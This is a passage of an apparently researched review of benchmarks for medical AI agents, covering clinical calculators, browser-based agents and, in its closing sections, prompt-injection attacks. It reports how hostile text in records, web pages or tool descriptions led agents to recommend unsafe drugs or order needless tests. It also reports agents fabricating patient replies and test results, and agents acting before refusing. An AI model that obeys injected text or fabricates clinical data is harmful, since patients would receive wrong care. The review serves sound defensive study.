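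*Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations* (Goodell, Chu and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of help on 48 calculation tasks: retrieval of reference text, a code interpreter, and a set of task-specific calculators called OpenMedCalc. Over 10,000 trials, the task-specific calculators reduced errors the most, from 88% to 16% of answers for Llama-based models and from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based models.

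If both families used the same calculators, the gap between 16% and 4.8% must come mostly from differences in how well the models picked a tool and filled in its inputs. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, a 2026 review, cites these results to support the general principle that validated tools should do the computing, while the language model should choose among them and explain the result.

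### Finding the inputs

Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, built a system on this principle and published it in October 2026. It works in three stages:

1. Software looks up a calculator on sites such as MDCalc, a popular collection of medical calculators. A language model turns what it finds into a list of inputs, units, rules and exceptions.
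2. GPT-5.5 writes a Python program from the list. The software runs the program on eight past cases with known answers and sends any errors back to GPT-5.5, which has up to four rounds to repair them.
3. For each new patient, a small model, Qwen3-8B, reads the note and fills in the inputs, and the stored program computes the answer.

The researchers tested the system on the 1,100 questions of the corrected benchmark.

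| Configuration | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with one worked example, no calculator | 62.73% |
| Qwen3-8B after training, no calculator | 69.46% |
| Trained Qwen3-8B, calculators written from memory and not repaired | 73.27% |
| Full system | 86.73% |

Calculators that GPT-5.5 wrote from memory added less than four percentage points. Looking up the rules and repairing the code added another 13 points, but the experiment did not measure the effect of each step separately.

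Zhong and colleagues also cite a result that Anthropic published in February 2026, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.24% by writing its own Python for each question. Ready-made calculators therefore no longer have a clear advantage in accuracy over a strong general model. They are still more consistent, because a hospital can inspect a stored calculator once and know that it will apply the same formula to every patient. A model that writes the formula afresh each time may use different versions for two similar patients. The extraction model is also small enough to run inside the hospital.

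The trained extraction model got 97.47% of the individual inputs right. The 55 calculators have 328 required inputs, or about six each. If every input is equally likely to be right and the errors are independent, then:

P(all six inputs are right) = 0.9747⁶ ≈ 0.857

This is within about one percentage point of the final score of 86.73%, but the match is partly a coincidence. Only 80 of the 146 wrong answers involved a wrong input. In the other 66, the inputs were right, but the program was faulty or rounded or formatted the answer incorrectly. The formula also predicts about 157 cases with at least one wrong input, roughly twice the 80 that led to a wrong answer. Either several errors fell in the same note, or some of them made no difference.

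An agent can misread a value in a patient's record and still calculate the right score. The HEART score, which estimates the risk of a serious cardiac event in patients with chest pain, gives one point for any age from 45 to 64, so an agent that read 47 as 57 would still get the right total. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *MedCalc-Pro*. In their easiest setting, their best configuration had an extraction accuracy of only 53.56%, but 80.15% of its final scores were correct.

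The formula is still useful for showing how the risk of error grows with the number of inputs in a score. The point-based calculators in MedCalc-Bench have between three and 31 inputs. By this formula, an agent that fills in each input correctly 97.47% of the time would get all three right 93% of the time, but all 31 only 45% of the time.

One failure reported by Zhong and colleagues shows that an input can be hard to find when the note only implies it. A 47-year-old man with chest pain had diabetes and high blood pressure and took atorvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The note did not list high cholesterol as a diagnosis, and the extraction model recorded it as absent. The calculator therefore counted two risk factors instead of three and returned a HEART score of 4 instead of 5. Doctors treat both scores as moderate risk, but the same error could turn a 4 into a 3, which counts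 as low risk.

The researchers had told the model to enter "false" for absent yes-or-no criteria and to leave other missing values empty. A note that never mentions diabetes may therefore count as evidence that the patient does not have it. This convention is reasonable for a benchmark with tidy notes, but in a hospital it would make patients with sparse records look healthier than they are. The date of an input matters too. In Krohn-Grimberghe's tests, models sometimes took values from the wrong hospital admission when a note described several.

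Software can catch some of these mistakes before the calculator runs. Zhao and colleagues' agent checks that every input is present and has the right type, that categories come from the allowed list and that the units match. It then compares the inputs with the patient's text and repeats the extraction if anything is wrong. With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, removing all these checks lowered the share of correct scores from 59.53% to 53.36% on cases that needed several calculators.

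### Choosing the calculator

Most of these questions name the calculator, so the model doesn't have to choose one. Wan, Jin and colleagues (2024) made the first comparison with people in *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support*. They removed the calculator from published case reports and asked which one the doctors had used. Each of the 1,009 questions offered four calculators and "none of the above". OpenAI's o1 did best of nine models, scoring 75.4% on the full set. On the 100 questions that two medical trainees also answered, o1 scored 66.0% and the trainees averaged 79.5%.

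The two trainees behind that average scored 90.0% and 69.0%, and they gave the same answer to only 69 of the 100 questions. Two people are too few to set a human standard, and some questions probably had more than one good answer, since the original doctors may have used several calculators. The questions also never offered two calculators with a similar purpose, which made the task easier. Some of the models' mistakes were about timing. GPT-4o, for example, could rule out calculating a SOFA score, which tracks organ failure, because the patient already had one, although doctors repeat the score to see whether a patient is getting worse.

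In *AgentMD*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models choose from a library of 2,164 medical calculators. A search engine narrowed the library to ten candidates, and the model picked one. GPT-4 picked the right calculator for 82.3% of 350 multiple-choice questions, and GPT-3.5 for 66.3%. The search engine's first result was right for 72.3%, so taking that result was better than letting GPT-3.5 choose. With GPT-4, AgentMD answered 87.7% of the questions correctly. This can exceed the share of correct calculator choices because the wrong calculator can still lead to the right option in a multiple-choice test.

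Doctors usually describe a goal and leave the calculator unnamed. MedCalc-Pro, which Zhao and colleagues published in July 2026, has 2,268 cases and 77 calculators, and some of its questions are of this vaguer kind. One asks which tools would help assess a patient's risks of stroke and bleeding before treatment with blood thinners, and the answer is a separate score for each risk. The researchers measured selection with F1, which combines the precision and recall of the agent's choices:

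F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With gpt-oss-120b, their agent reached an F1 of 99.62% when the question named the calculator and 59.97% when it had to find several from a vague request. In the vague cases, 883 of the 1,120 errors came from calculators that the search missed, that the model failed to select or that it added needlessly. When the question named the calculator, 929 of 936 errors concerned the inputs. These counts are evidence against their suggestion that the main difficulty in the vague cases shifts from choosing calculators to extracting inputs.

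The answer key partly explains the low score. For most of the vague cases, Zhao and colleagues took all the MedCalc-Bench questions about one patient and treated the calculators in them as the complete correct set. GPT-5.1 then wrote a request to match that set. An agent that proposed another sensible calculator would lose points, so 60% understates how often its choices would have satisfied a doctor.

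*MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also required the agent to fetch the data. The benchmark has 118 tasks, each with a vague request and a patient in a hospital database. In the paper's example, a doctor describes a patient with chest pain and asks the agent to assess how ill the patient is, the risk of a heart attack, the likely benefit of early surgery and the danger of contrast dye to the kidneys. The request names no calculator, but the expected answer is four scores. The agent can query the database, search the web and run Python, but it has no ready-made calculators.

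Zhu and colleagues tested 23 models and scored each step separately. The selection score is the share of required calculators that the agent used, the evidence score is the share of required inputs that it retrieved correctly, and the calculation score is the share of the calculators it used that gave the right result. The table shows selected models, all from 2025 or earlier except CalcMate, which the researchers trained themselves.

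| Model | Selection | Evidence | Calculation | Python calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.66% | 71.08% | 33.92% | 3.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.60% | 53.86% | 27.80% | 1.68 |
| GPT-5 | 59.81% | 53.12% | 26.70% | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.05% | 55.45% | 26.49% | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.87% | 19.30% | 1.01% | 3.41 |
| CalcMate-30B | 65.66% | 75.31% | 20.07% | 8.21 |

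Even the best model got only a third of its results right. The calculation score is low partly because earlier mistakes carry over, since a calculator with a wrong input usually gives a wrong result. The selection score has the same weakness as in MedCalc-Pro, because another sequence of calculators might have served the patient as well as the expected one, which GPT-5 drew up and people reviewed. Anthropic has replaced Opus 4.5 several times since, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

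### Reluctance to use calculators

Zhu and colleagues conclude that models show a "marked reluctance" to use tools for arithmetic. Most of the 23 models made fewer than one Python call per task, although a task usually involved several scores. GPT-5 ran Python about once in 17 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception and made almost four calls per task.

It isn't clear how much worse these models did because they rarely used Python. GPT-5 hardly used it but scored within about one percentage point of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which either used it in most tasks or used it several times in some. Llama 3.1 70B ran Python more than three times per task and got 1% of its results right. Many clinical scores only require adding up a few points, which a strong model can do without running code.

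Failing to look up the rules probably did more harm. Claude Opus 4.5 searched the web about once in 12 tasks, so it wrote nearly all its formulas and scoring tables from memory. Krohn-Grimberghe's results suggest that relying on memory lowers accuracy, since supplying the rules raised it by about 30 percentage points or more. A model can often recall the HEART score but is less likely to know a rarely used scale for cognitive decline. The models did worse on neurology and psychiatry tasks than on intensive care tasks.

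Zhu and colleagues trained CalcMate to look up each calculator, query the database and run code for every score. In the smaller, four-billion-parameter version, training raised the calculation score from 3.08% to 15.02% and the evidence score from 9.34% to 71.06%. They also trained it to plan, so tool use doesn't account for the whole gain. Frequent tool use didn't make up for a weaker model. The larger CalcMate matched Claude Opus 4.5 on selection and surpassed it on evidence but got far fewer results right.

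If a hospital has validated calculators, its application can require the model to use them by rejecting any answer that contains a dose or risk score without a matching calculator call. The application would then also have a record of the inputs used to calculate each number.

### Interpreting the result

Most of these tests end once the agent has calculated a result, so there is much less evidence about what agents do with it. AgentMD is an exception because each calculator in its library comes with text that explains the result. Jin and colleagues had three people review 100 of the calculators, and on average they judged the explanations to be 89.0% correct.

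The researchers also used AgentMD to apply 16 common emergency calculators to 698 notes from Yale's emergency department. For each calculator, two physicians reviewed the five patients AgentMD had ranked at highest risk. They judged the calculator suitable for the patient in 80.6% of their ratings and unsuitable in 10.6%. Where it was at least partly suitable, they rated 52.3% of the calculations as correct and another 28.5% as partly correct. They considered 68.6% of these results useful.

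The two calculators with the lowest ratings were the HEART score and a rule for deciding whether an injured patient needs a neck scan. AgentMD had made wrong assumptions about missing values for both. The way the researchers chose patients may have exaggerated the error rate, because an error that inflates a score also moves the patient up the ranking. For the same reason, the physicians would have seen few patients whose risk AgentMD had underestimated, although these are the most important patients for a hospital not to miss.

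### Faulty calculators and faulty answer keys

A calculator that always gives the same output for the same inputs can still be wrong every time. One program that GPT-5.5 wrote for Zhong and colleagues converts doses between steroids. It searched the drug's name for "cortisone" before searching for "hydrocortisone". Because "hydrocortisone" contains "cortisone", the program treated it as cortisone, a weaker drug. For a patient on 162.935 mg of hydrocortisone, it gave an equivalent dexamethasone dose of 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg, which is 19% too low. The program had already gone through the testing and repair stage. Zhong and colleagues warn that eight random cases may not cover every branch of a calculator.

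Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 write the calculators in AgentMD's library from the abstracts of medical papers. They ran five unit tests on each of the 50 most cited calculators and 50 others chosen at random. Each test ran a program on known inputs and compared the output with an answer worked out by hand. The programs passed 91.6% of these 500 tests. They passed 84.0% of 100 harder tests, many of which used values close to a cutoff. A small error near a cutoff can change a patient's treatment, so a hospital should put most of its tests there.

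The reviewers judged the logic to be correct in 87.6% of the programs. If the same held for the whole library, more than 250 of the 2,164 calculators would have faulty logic. The real figure is uncertain because half of the calculators in the sample were well known. The researchers found no online version to check against for 96% of the randomly chosen ones.

Calculators written by people have errors too. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 in the 55 that produce MedCalc-Bench's reference answers, including these:

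- The CKD-EPI formula used the constant 0.7 for men, which applies to women, instead of 0.9. An 80-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.2 mg/dL would get a result of 45 instead of 61.
- The conversion from a fentanyl patch to the equivalent dose of morphine used a factor of 0.13 instead of 2.4. A patch that releases 25 micrograms an hour would count as about 3 mg of morphine a day instead of 60.
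- In a score that adds up a patient's chronic diseases, a misspelling of "liver disease" in the code meant that nobody received points for it.

Some of the other corrections are updates. For example, Krohn-Grimberghe replaced one version of a liver score with a newer one, but either may be right depending on which version a hospital uses. He worked alone and relied heavily on language models to find the errors, but he also checked the calculators against their clinical sources and wrote tests for each.

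The inputs in the answer key had problems as well. For the original benchmark, GPT-4 extracted them from the notes and medical professionals checked them. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute every answer five times without seeing the original. They accepted a new answer if at least four runs agreed, or if three agreed and a fourth was close. Of the 1,047 original answers, 220 differed from the new one by more than 5%, and another 66 belonged to questions that did not suit the patient or could not be answered from the note. Together these make up 27% of the test. One question asked for a correction that applies to high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

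Five runs of the same model can share a mistake, so three physicians recomputed 50 of the cases where the new and original answers differed most. They agreed with the new answer in 37 cases and with the original in ten. Because these cases were selected for their large differences, the 20% agreement with the original answers doesn't apply to the full set. Four leading models scored 16 to 23 percentage points higher when graded against the new answers than against the original ones.

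The errors also affect training. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, one rewarded for matching the original answers and one for matching the new ones. On the 50 cases that physicians had recomputed, the copy trained on the new answers averaged 51.9% late in training, and the other averaged 38.4%.

Scores from different versions of MedCalc-Bench are therefore not comparable. Krohn-Grimberghe lists 61.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 with Python, which Ye and colleagues believe Anthropic measured against the original answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released a few months later, scored 86.24% against corrected answers. Much of the apparent improvement may come from the corrections to the answers.

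## Tests of agents that work through a browser

An agent can use record tools and calculators only where someone has built them, but one that works through a browser can in principle also use systems without such tools. An insurer may accept requests only through its own website, an old hospital program may have no API, and a clinic may offer its open appointments on a booking page. Researchers who shadowed hospital billing staff watched them switch between such systems and track down documents, according to Stanford Medicine (2026). Treatment guidelines are also mostly web pages.

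### One order, two interfaces

Suppose a doctor wants a magnesium test for patient 23 at eight the next morning. With a record API, the model could order it in one tool call:

```json
{
  "name": "fhir_service_request_create",
  "arguments": {
    "patient": "23",
    "code": "MG",
    "occurrence": "2023-11-14T08:00:00Z"
  }
}
```

On a screen, the same order takes a series of actions. In the format of *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on hospital paperwork, they might look like this:

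```
type_text_coord("23", 310, 92)
key_press("Enter")
click_coord(402, 216)
click_coord(118, 540)
type_text_coord("magnesium", 480, 188)
click_coord(455, 231)
type_text_coord("11/14/2023 08:00", 610, 402)
click_coord(1180, 742)
```

The numbers are screen positions in pixels. The agent searches for the patient, opens her chart and the order page, picks the test, enters the time and clicks "Sign".

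Before the tool call takes effect, the application can check that patient 23 is the one the doctor asked about and that MG is on the hospital's list of tests. It can also identify the write call by the tool's name and hold it for approval. When the agent clicks instead, the application receives only coordinates. The last click might sign the order, cancel it or sign an order for a different patient, so the application cannot enforce a rule against unapproved write calls.

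A hospital can recover some of this control. Browsers can describe a page as an accessibility tree, a structured list of its buttons and fields that screen readers for blind people also use. An agent that works from the tree names the button it will click, so software can block the click. The browser also has to send the order to the server as a web request. *MedCUA-Bench* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of screen agents in clinical software, records these requests and their contents for grading. A hospital could use the same technique to hold a request until someone approves it, if the hospital can decode its record system's format.

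### Insurance portals and faxes

Bedi and colleagues watched administrative staff for more than 100 hours and built imitations of an EHR, two insurers' portals and a fax service. Of their 135 tasks, 60 involve prior authorization (asking an insurer to approve care in advance), 60 involve denied claims and 15 involve orders for medical equipment. In one equipment task, the patient needs a feeding pump, but the examination that supports the order is more than six months old and her insurer requires a newer one. The agent should fax nothing, leave the order on the worklist and write a note explaining why.

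The tasks contain 1,698 checks, or about 13 each, and an agent must pass every check in a task to complete it. A program performs 1,177 of the checks, and GPT-5.4 judges the other 521, which concern free text such as notes and appeals. In a sample, human reviewers agreed with 93.3% of GPT-5.4's judgments.

In the main test, which used screenshots, Claude Opus 4.6 did best when it ran in Anthropic's own computer-use program. The same model's score varied widely with the set-up:

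| Set-up for Claude Opus 4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Screenshots, the researchers' agent program | 14.8% |
| Screenshots, Anthropic's program | 36.3% |
| Accessibility tree, the researchers' agent program | 51.9% |

The tree's advantage came from its readable labels, from showing the agent the whole page without scrolling, and from dedicated commands for downloading and uploading files. With screenshots and the researchers' program, Opus completed none of the 15 equipment tasks, all of which involve documents, but it completed 11 with Anthropic's program. Real portals rarely have labels as clean and stable as those in the test.

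In Anthropic's program, Opus passed 78.4% of the individual checks. If its failures were independent, it would complete an average task only about 5% of the time:

0.784^12.6 ≈ 0.05

Opus completed 36.3% of the tasks, so the failures must cluster in certain tasks. This fits the three problems that Bedi and colleagues saw most often in Opus's attempts. The agent reached an insurer's portal without a detail it needed from the record and did not go back for it, avoided downloading and uploading files, or lost information it had read because it had not saved it in the notepad provided. Any of these can cause a series of later checks to fail.

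HealthAdminBench is easier than the real work in some ways. It has no login codes, CAPTCHAs or sessions that expire. The guidance for a prior authorization task marks the tabs that the grader checks and includes an instruction to visit them in order, which no hospital's software would provide. *CHI-Bench* (2026) also notes that the test has no separate library of insurers' policies to consult and no live conversation with a patient or colleague.

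Newer models have scored higher, but under different conditions. Steel.dev's *HealthAdminBench*, a leaderboard page from June 2026, lists 51.9% for both Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran these trials on its own version of the test and gave the agents a written guide to each portal. Opus 4.8 also graded the agents' free text, including its own.

### Finding the right button

*CarePilot* (Ghosh, Ashraf and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can choose the right kind of action at each step of a task. It has 1,100 tasks in five clinical programs, including image viewers and the open-source record system OpenEMR. For each recorded screenshot, the model chooses among six actions, such as click, scroll and zoom. A task counts as correct only if every choice matches the annotators' label.

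The researchers' own agent, also called CarePilot, is built on the small model Qwen 3 VL 8B. It uses text recognition and button detection and keeps a memory of earlier steps. During training, a second copy of the model criticized its choices. CarePilot got 90.2% of the steps and 51.5% of the tasks right, compared with 85.2% and 36.2% for GPT-5. However, CarePilot had trained on other tasks in the same four programs, and GPT-5 had not. On about 50 tasks in a fifth program, CarePilot scored 38.2% and GPT-5 scored 34.8%, a difference of about two tasks. GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick often failed in the middle of a task by choosing the wrong kind of action, such as zooming when they should have clicked on a tool.

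*MedSPOT* (Shakeel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tests only whether models can identify where to click on a screen. Its 216 tasks come from ten medical imaging programs and take two or three clicks each. The model reads an instruction, looks at a screenshot and gives the point to click. If the point lies outside the right control, the task ends.

GUI-Actor, a small model that specializes in operating screens, completed 43.5% of the tasks, while GPT-5 completed 2.8%. GPT-5 confused toolbar items in 97 of its 207 classified errors and clicked far from the target in 67. Average scores across models also varied by program, from 5.8% in RadiAnt to 30.4% in ITK-SNAP.

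These results are a poor guide to how well current models use a screen. By September 2026, screen agents had surpassed people on many standard general tests, as Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) report in *cua-speedrun*, although speed and cost still hindered wide use.

Agents' success on simplified screens may not carry over to real clinical software. Yu and colleagues gave 23 models 216 tasks in two wordings, one that stated only the goal and one that listed the steps. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 54.2% of all attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 in about 52.6%. Most of the tasks ran on web pages that imitate clinical programs. In the real OpenEMR, no model succeeded in more than 8.3% of attempts, or two out of 24. Yu and colleagues cite nested menus, pop-up windows and dense forms with small targets as reasons. The limit of 30 actions may also have contributed.

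Their scoring also penalizes harm, which the other screen tests mostly leave out:

score = task completed (1 or 0) − sum of penalties, kept between −1 and 1

A critical violation, meaning one that could directly harm a patient, lowers the score by 1 point, a major violation by 0.3 and a minor one by 0.05. An agent that completes a form but commits one critical violation therefore scores 0, the same as an agent that does nothing. A critical violation also ends the attempt immediately. GPT-5.4 ran out of actions in 43.3% of its attempts, and critical violations could have ended at most about 2.5% of them.

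### The same tasks through both interfaces

None of these tests shows whether the agents would have done better with record tools. *MedUIGym* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) compared record tools with screen use. GLM-5.3-Flash, a downloadable model from Zhipu AI, attempted 601 tasks from 17 collections, once through database queries or FHIR requests and once through the screen of a simulated EHR. The records and grading rules were the same both times.

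| Tasks | Record tools | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight collections | 64.7 | 44.7 |
| Average of nine other collections | 69.3 | 43.5 |
| 396 tasks with identical instructions | 63.8 | 42.8 |
| EHR-Complex (searches across many records) | 64.7 | 5.9 |
| MedAgentBench | 53.3 | 80.0 |

The model solved 173 tasks with record tools that it failed on the screen, and the reverse was true for 81 tasks. The gap was just as large when the instructions were identical, so differences in wording can't explain it. MedAgentBench is an exception, but the comparison includes only about 30 of its tasks.

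An agent that works through a browser can miss records because filters from an earlier search may still be active, whereas a record query includes all its conditions each time. In one task, the agent had to review a patient's history of contraception. The record query returned entries going back to 2012. In the browser, the agent searched for one drug while a filter for 2018 to 2020 was still active. It later cleared the dates but did not repeat the search. Both answers earned the same score, so the score did not show that the agent had missed part of the record in the browser.

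GPT-6.1 Terra, an OpenAI model, reviewed the 601 screen attempts and found interface errors in 156. In 98 tasks the agent had acted on the wrong control or record, and in 46 it had filled in a search or form incorrectly. The agent still earned full credit on 53 of the 156. In one case, it clicked on the notes field when it meant to save an order for a vaccine booster, but the form stayed open and it found the right button. It would not get that warning if it signed an order in the wrong patient's chart.

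Working through the screen appears to hurt agents much more on long tasks. In the November 2026 retest of PhysicianBench, the Stanford test by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash completed 55% of the tasks with record tools. In MedUIGym, a version of the same model completed 3% of those tasks on the screen. The agent programs also differed, and Qiao and colleagues allowed at most 100 actions, which is tight for tasks this long. GPT-6.1 Terra had the highest overall score of the seven models they compared on the 601 tasks, but it completed one of the ten PhysicianBench tasks it attempted.

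Screen agents were also inconsistent. On the nine collections in the second row of the table, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded in 45.4% of single attempts. When given 16 attempts at each task, it succeeded at least once on 78.8% of the tasks but succeeded every time on only 11.3%.

Outside healthcare, agents that work through a screen sometimes match or beat those that use APIs or a command line. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026), the scores for screens and APIs differed by less than four points on tasks from four competitions, and the screen was ahead in two. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the best screen agent with the best command-line agent on 440 desktop tasks. The screen agent scored 59.1% and the command-line agent 48.2%, but the command-line agent reached 69.3% after the researchers filled gaps in its set of command skills. Because typed interfaces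 help only as far as they cover the work, these results favor using a hospital's record tools wherever they include the function an agent needs, and a screen for the rest.

### The web as a source of medical facts

An agent can also use a browser to look up medical knowledge. In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (*npj Digital Medicine*, February 2026), Liu, Carrero and colleagues tested whether general-purpose agents make better clinical decisions than a model alone. The main agent was OpenManus, an open-source program that ran on Meta's Llama 4 and could browse the web, run code and edit text files. One version also had a tool for medical images. None of the agents had a record API, so the results don't apply to agents that query patient records.

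The table compares OpenManus with Llama 4 alone on text tasks. In the two sets of simulated consultations, the agent had extra instructions to act as a physician's assistant and use its tools.

| Test | Llama 4 alone | OpenManus | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations based on exam cases | 51.4% | 60.3% | 11.6 times | 2.1 times |
| Consultations based on hospital records | 21.0% | 27.5% | 14.6 times | 3.7 times |
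| Difficult medical questions | 23.2% | 30.3% | 106 times | 250 times |
| Biology and medicine questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 5.0% | 8.6% | 14.0 times | 1.6 times |

Only the gain on the difficult medical questions was statistically significant. The researchers summarize the overhead as more than ten times the tokens and at least twice the response time, but without the extra instructions, OpenManus used only 6.4 times the tokens and 1.2 times the time on the exam cases, and it scored slightly below Llama 4 alone. The ratio of 250 is so high because Llama 4 took only 0.08 seconds to answer a multiple-choice question.

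The agents also made up patients' replies and test results that they had never requested. The version with the extra instructions did this in 205 of the 214 exam cases. A filter caught most of the fabrications, but some got into the agent's reasoning in 77 cases. Diagnoses were no less accurate in those cases, perhaps because the fabrications led the agent to ask more questions.

Encouraging an agent to use its tools seems to increase its web searches more than its reading of pages. On the exam cases in this study, OpenManus made 264 web searches without the extra instructions and 2,049 with them, but its calls to extract the content of a page stayed almost level, at 192 and 186. The agent may have relied largely on the titles and short extracts in the search results. Liu, Carrero and colleagues counted the searches but did not assess the pages, so their results don't show how often an outdated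 or unreliable page led to a wrong diagnosis.

An outdated page can cause a silent failure even when the agent copies the result correctly. The 2021 CKD-EPI formula gave 46 for the 80-year-old woman in the kidney example. The 2009 version, which many older pages still show, gives about 43 without its adjustment for Black patients. The usual boundary between mild-to-moderate and moderate-to-severe loss of kidney function is 45, so the two formulas would put her in different categories.

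A hospital can reduce this risk by limiting searches to guideline sites it has approved and requiring the agent to give the publication date and the passage behind each recommendation. A clinician could then check the source without repeating the search. A short list of approved sites would also give outsiders fewer places to plant hidden instructions.

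## Tests with hostile text in records, web pages and tool descriptions

A hospital can approve the websites its agent reads, but hostile text can also reach the agent through patient records and tool descriptions. The model receives all of this as one long text, along with the application's instructions and the doctor's request. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give some more weight than others, but this training produces only a tendency, and no mechanism inside the model prevents it from following a command written in a clinical note.

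Prompt injection is text in a document, web page or tool description that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. In a direct injection, the user types the text. In an indirect one, the attacker leaves it where the agent will later find it. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes this as a problem of authority, because the text influences the agent although its writer has no right to direct it. A chatbot misled by such text gives a bad answer, but an agent with write access can also act on it.

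### Where the text comes from and what it changes

Many people can write to a patient's record, including staff, other hospitals and patients who send messages. In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) considers attackers who use a staff account or a connected system to put hostile text into a free-text field. Doctors copy old notes into new ones, which could spread the text.

Even more people can add text to web pages. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) showed that text in ordinary page content, such as a product review, could make three real browser agents, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, click a button the attacker chose.

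Tool descriptions come from whoever runs the MCP server. The model reads them before it makes any call, so a hostile description can influence an agent that never uses the tool it describes. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) found that descriptions of unimportant tools could cause harmful calls to important ones.

Attacks through any of these routes can have different effects:

- **The choice of tool.** The agent uses the attacker's drug lookup instead of the hospital's.
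- **The arguments.** The agent calls the right tool but with another dose or patient number.
- **The destination of data.** The agent reads a record, as it should, and then passes part of it to an outside tool.

An attack can also change the agent's conclusion without causing any improper tool call.

### Tests in medical settings

Hostile text has succeeded most often against chat models without tools. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) reports on 12 simulated patient conversations, run three times with each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers added hostile text to one of the patient's messages and checked whether the model then recommended an unsafe or unsuitable treatment. It did so in 102 of 108 conversations, compared with four of 108 without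 the added text. In 75 of the 108, the bad advice was still there two turns later.

In October 2025, the researchers tried to make three larger models recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. They succeeded in all five attempts with GPT-5, all five with Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five with Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the models recommended it in the control conversations.

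These attackers had unusual power, though. In the second experiment, malicious code in the user's browser altered the message on its way to the model. An attacker with that much control over the browser could probably also change the model's answer on the screen. The results are therefore a poor guide to what a hostile sentence in a long record would do.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with tools in 14 fields of work. Its medical part is a simulated hospital with 22 tools, modeled on an existing MCP server for FHIR records. The agents had to diagnose patients, plan treatments and prepare bills. In the indirect attacks, the user made a legitimate request, but a third party had altered a tool description or other material the agent would read. A program then checked whether the agent had done what the attacker wanted.

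| Model and agent program | Ordinary tasks completed | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 57.8% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.5, OpenClaw | 91.0% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | 86.1% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Google ADK | 81.9% | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 66.4% | 51.7% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, OpenClaw | 91.0% | 65.9% |

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro completed the same share of ordinary tasks in the same agent program, but the attacks worked more than three times as often on DeepSeek. A hospital therefore can't infer an agent's resistance to attacks from its competence. GPT-5.4 completed many more ordinary tasks than GPT-5.2, and the attacks succeeded less often against it (37.5% versus 47.2%). These figures don't support the researchers' suggestion that newer models gain ability at the expense of security.

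An automated attacker had up to ten rounds to refine each attack against GPT-5.1, and the researchers kept only attacks that worked on it. They then used those attacks unchanged on every other model. This selection raises the attack success rates, particularly for models that resemble GPT-5.1. But an attacker who refined the text against Claude Opus 4.6 itself would probably succeed more than 16.6% of the time.

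Attacks worked best when the harmful action looked like ordinary medical care. Attempts to make agents prescribe a needlessly expensive drug succeeded in 31% to 93% of cases, depending on the agent. Attempts to make them order an absurd number of tests failed every time with five of the eight agents for which the researchers give detailed results.

In one case, the user asked for a diagnosis of a patient with rectal bleeding. An altered tool description contained an invented hospital policy favoring advanced tests. GPT-5.4 correctly diagnosed hemorrhoids, which a simple examination had revealed, but it also ordered a colonoscopy and an MRI scan with contrast dye. It would still have received full marks on a benchmark that graded only the diagnosis.

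Across all 14 fields, the researchers also saw agents make a harmful tool call and then refuse the request in their answer. This happened often in OpenAI's and Google's agent programs, perhaps because these programs send several tool calls at once. An agent that refuses a request may therefore have already acted on the record.

### Several agents reading the same note

Some medical systems have several models discuss a case, which might correct the error when hostile text misleads one of them. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested this on 591 questions from a medical licensing exam. Each case included one added passage arguing for a wrong answer, and the study used eight kinds of attack. An attack succeeded if a system that had answered correctly without the passage switched to the attacker's answer.

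With Llama 3.3 70B, the attacks succeeded in 52.2% of cases against a single model and 60.9% against a team called MDAgents. With Qwen3.8-27B, the rates were 28.7% and 26.8%. Discussion helps when participants make different mistakes, but here they had all read the same passage. In the Llama teams, a majority agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of cases without an attack and almost two thirds with one.

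The hardest attack to stop was a note that attributed the wrong answer to a team of specialists. It contained no instruction and read like the opinions that doctors write in records every day. Even with the best existing defense against it, the note succeeded against MDAgents in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama.

### Attacks through tool servers

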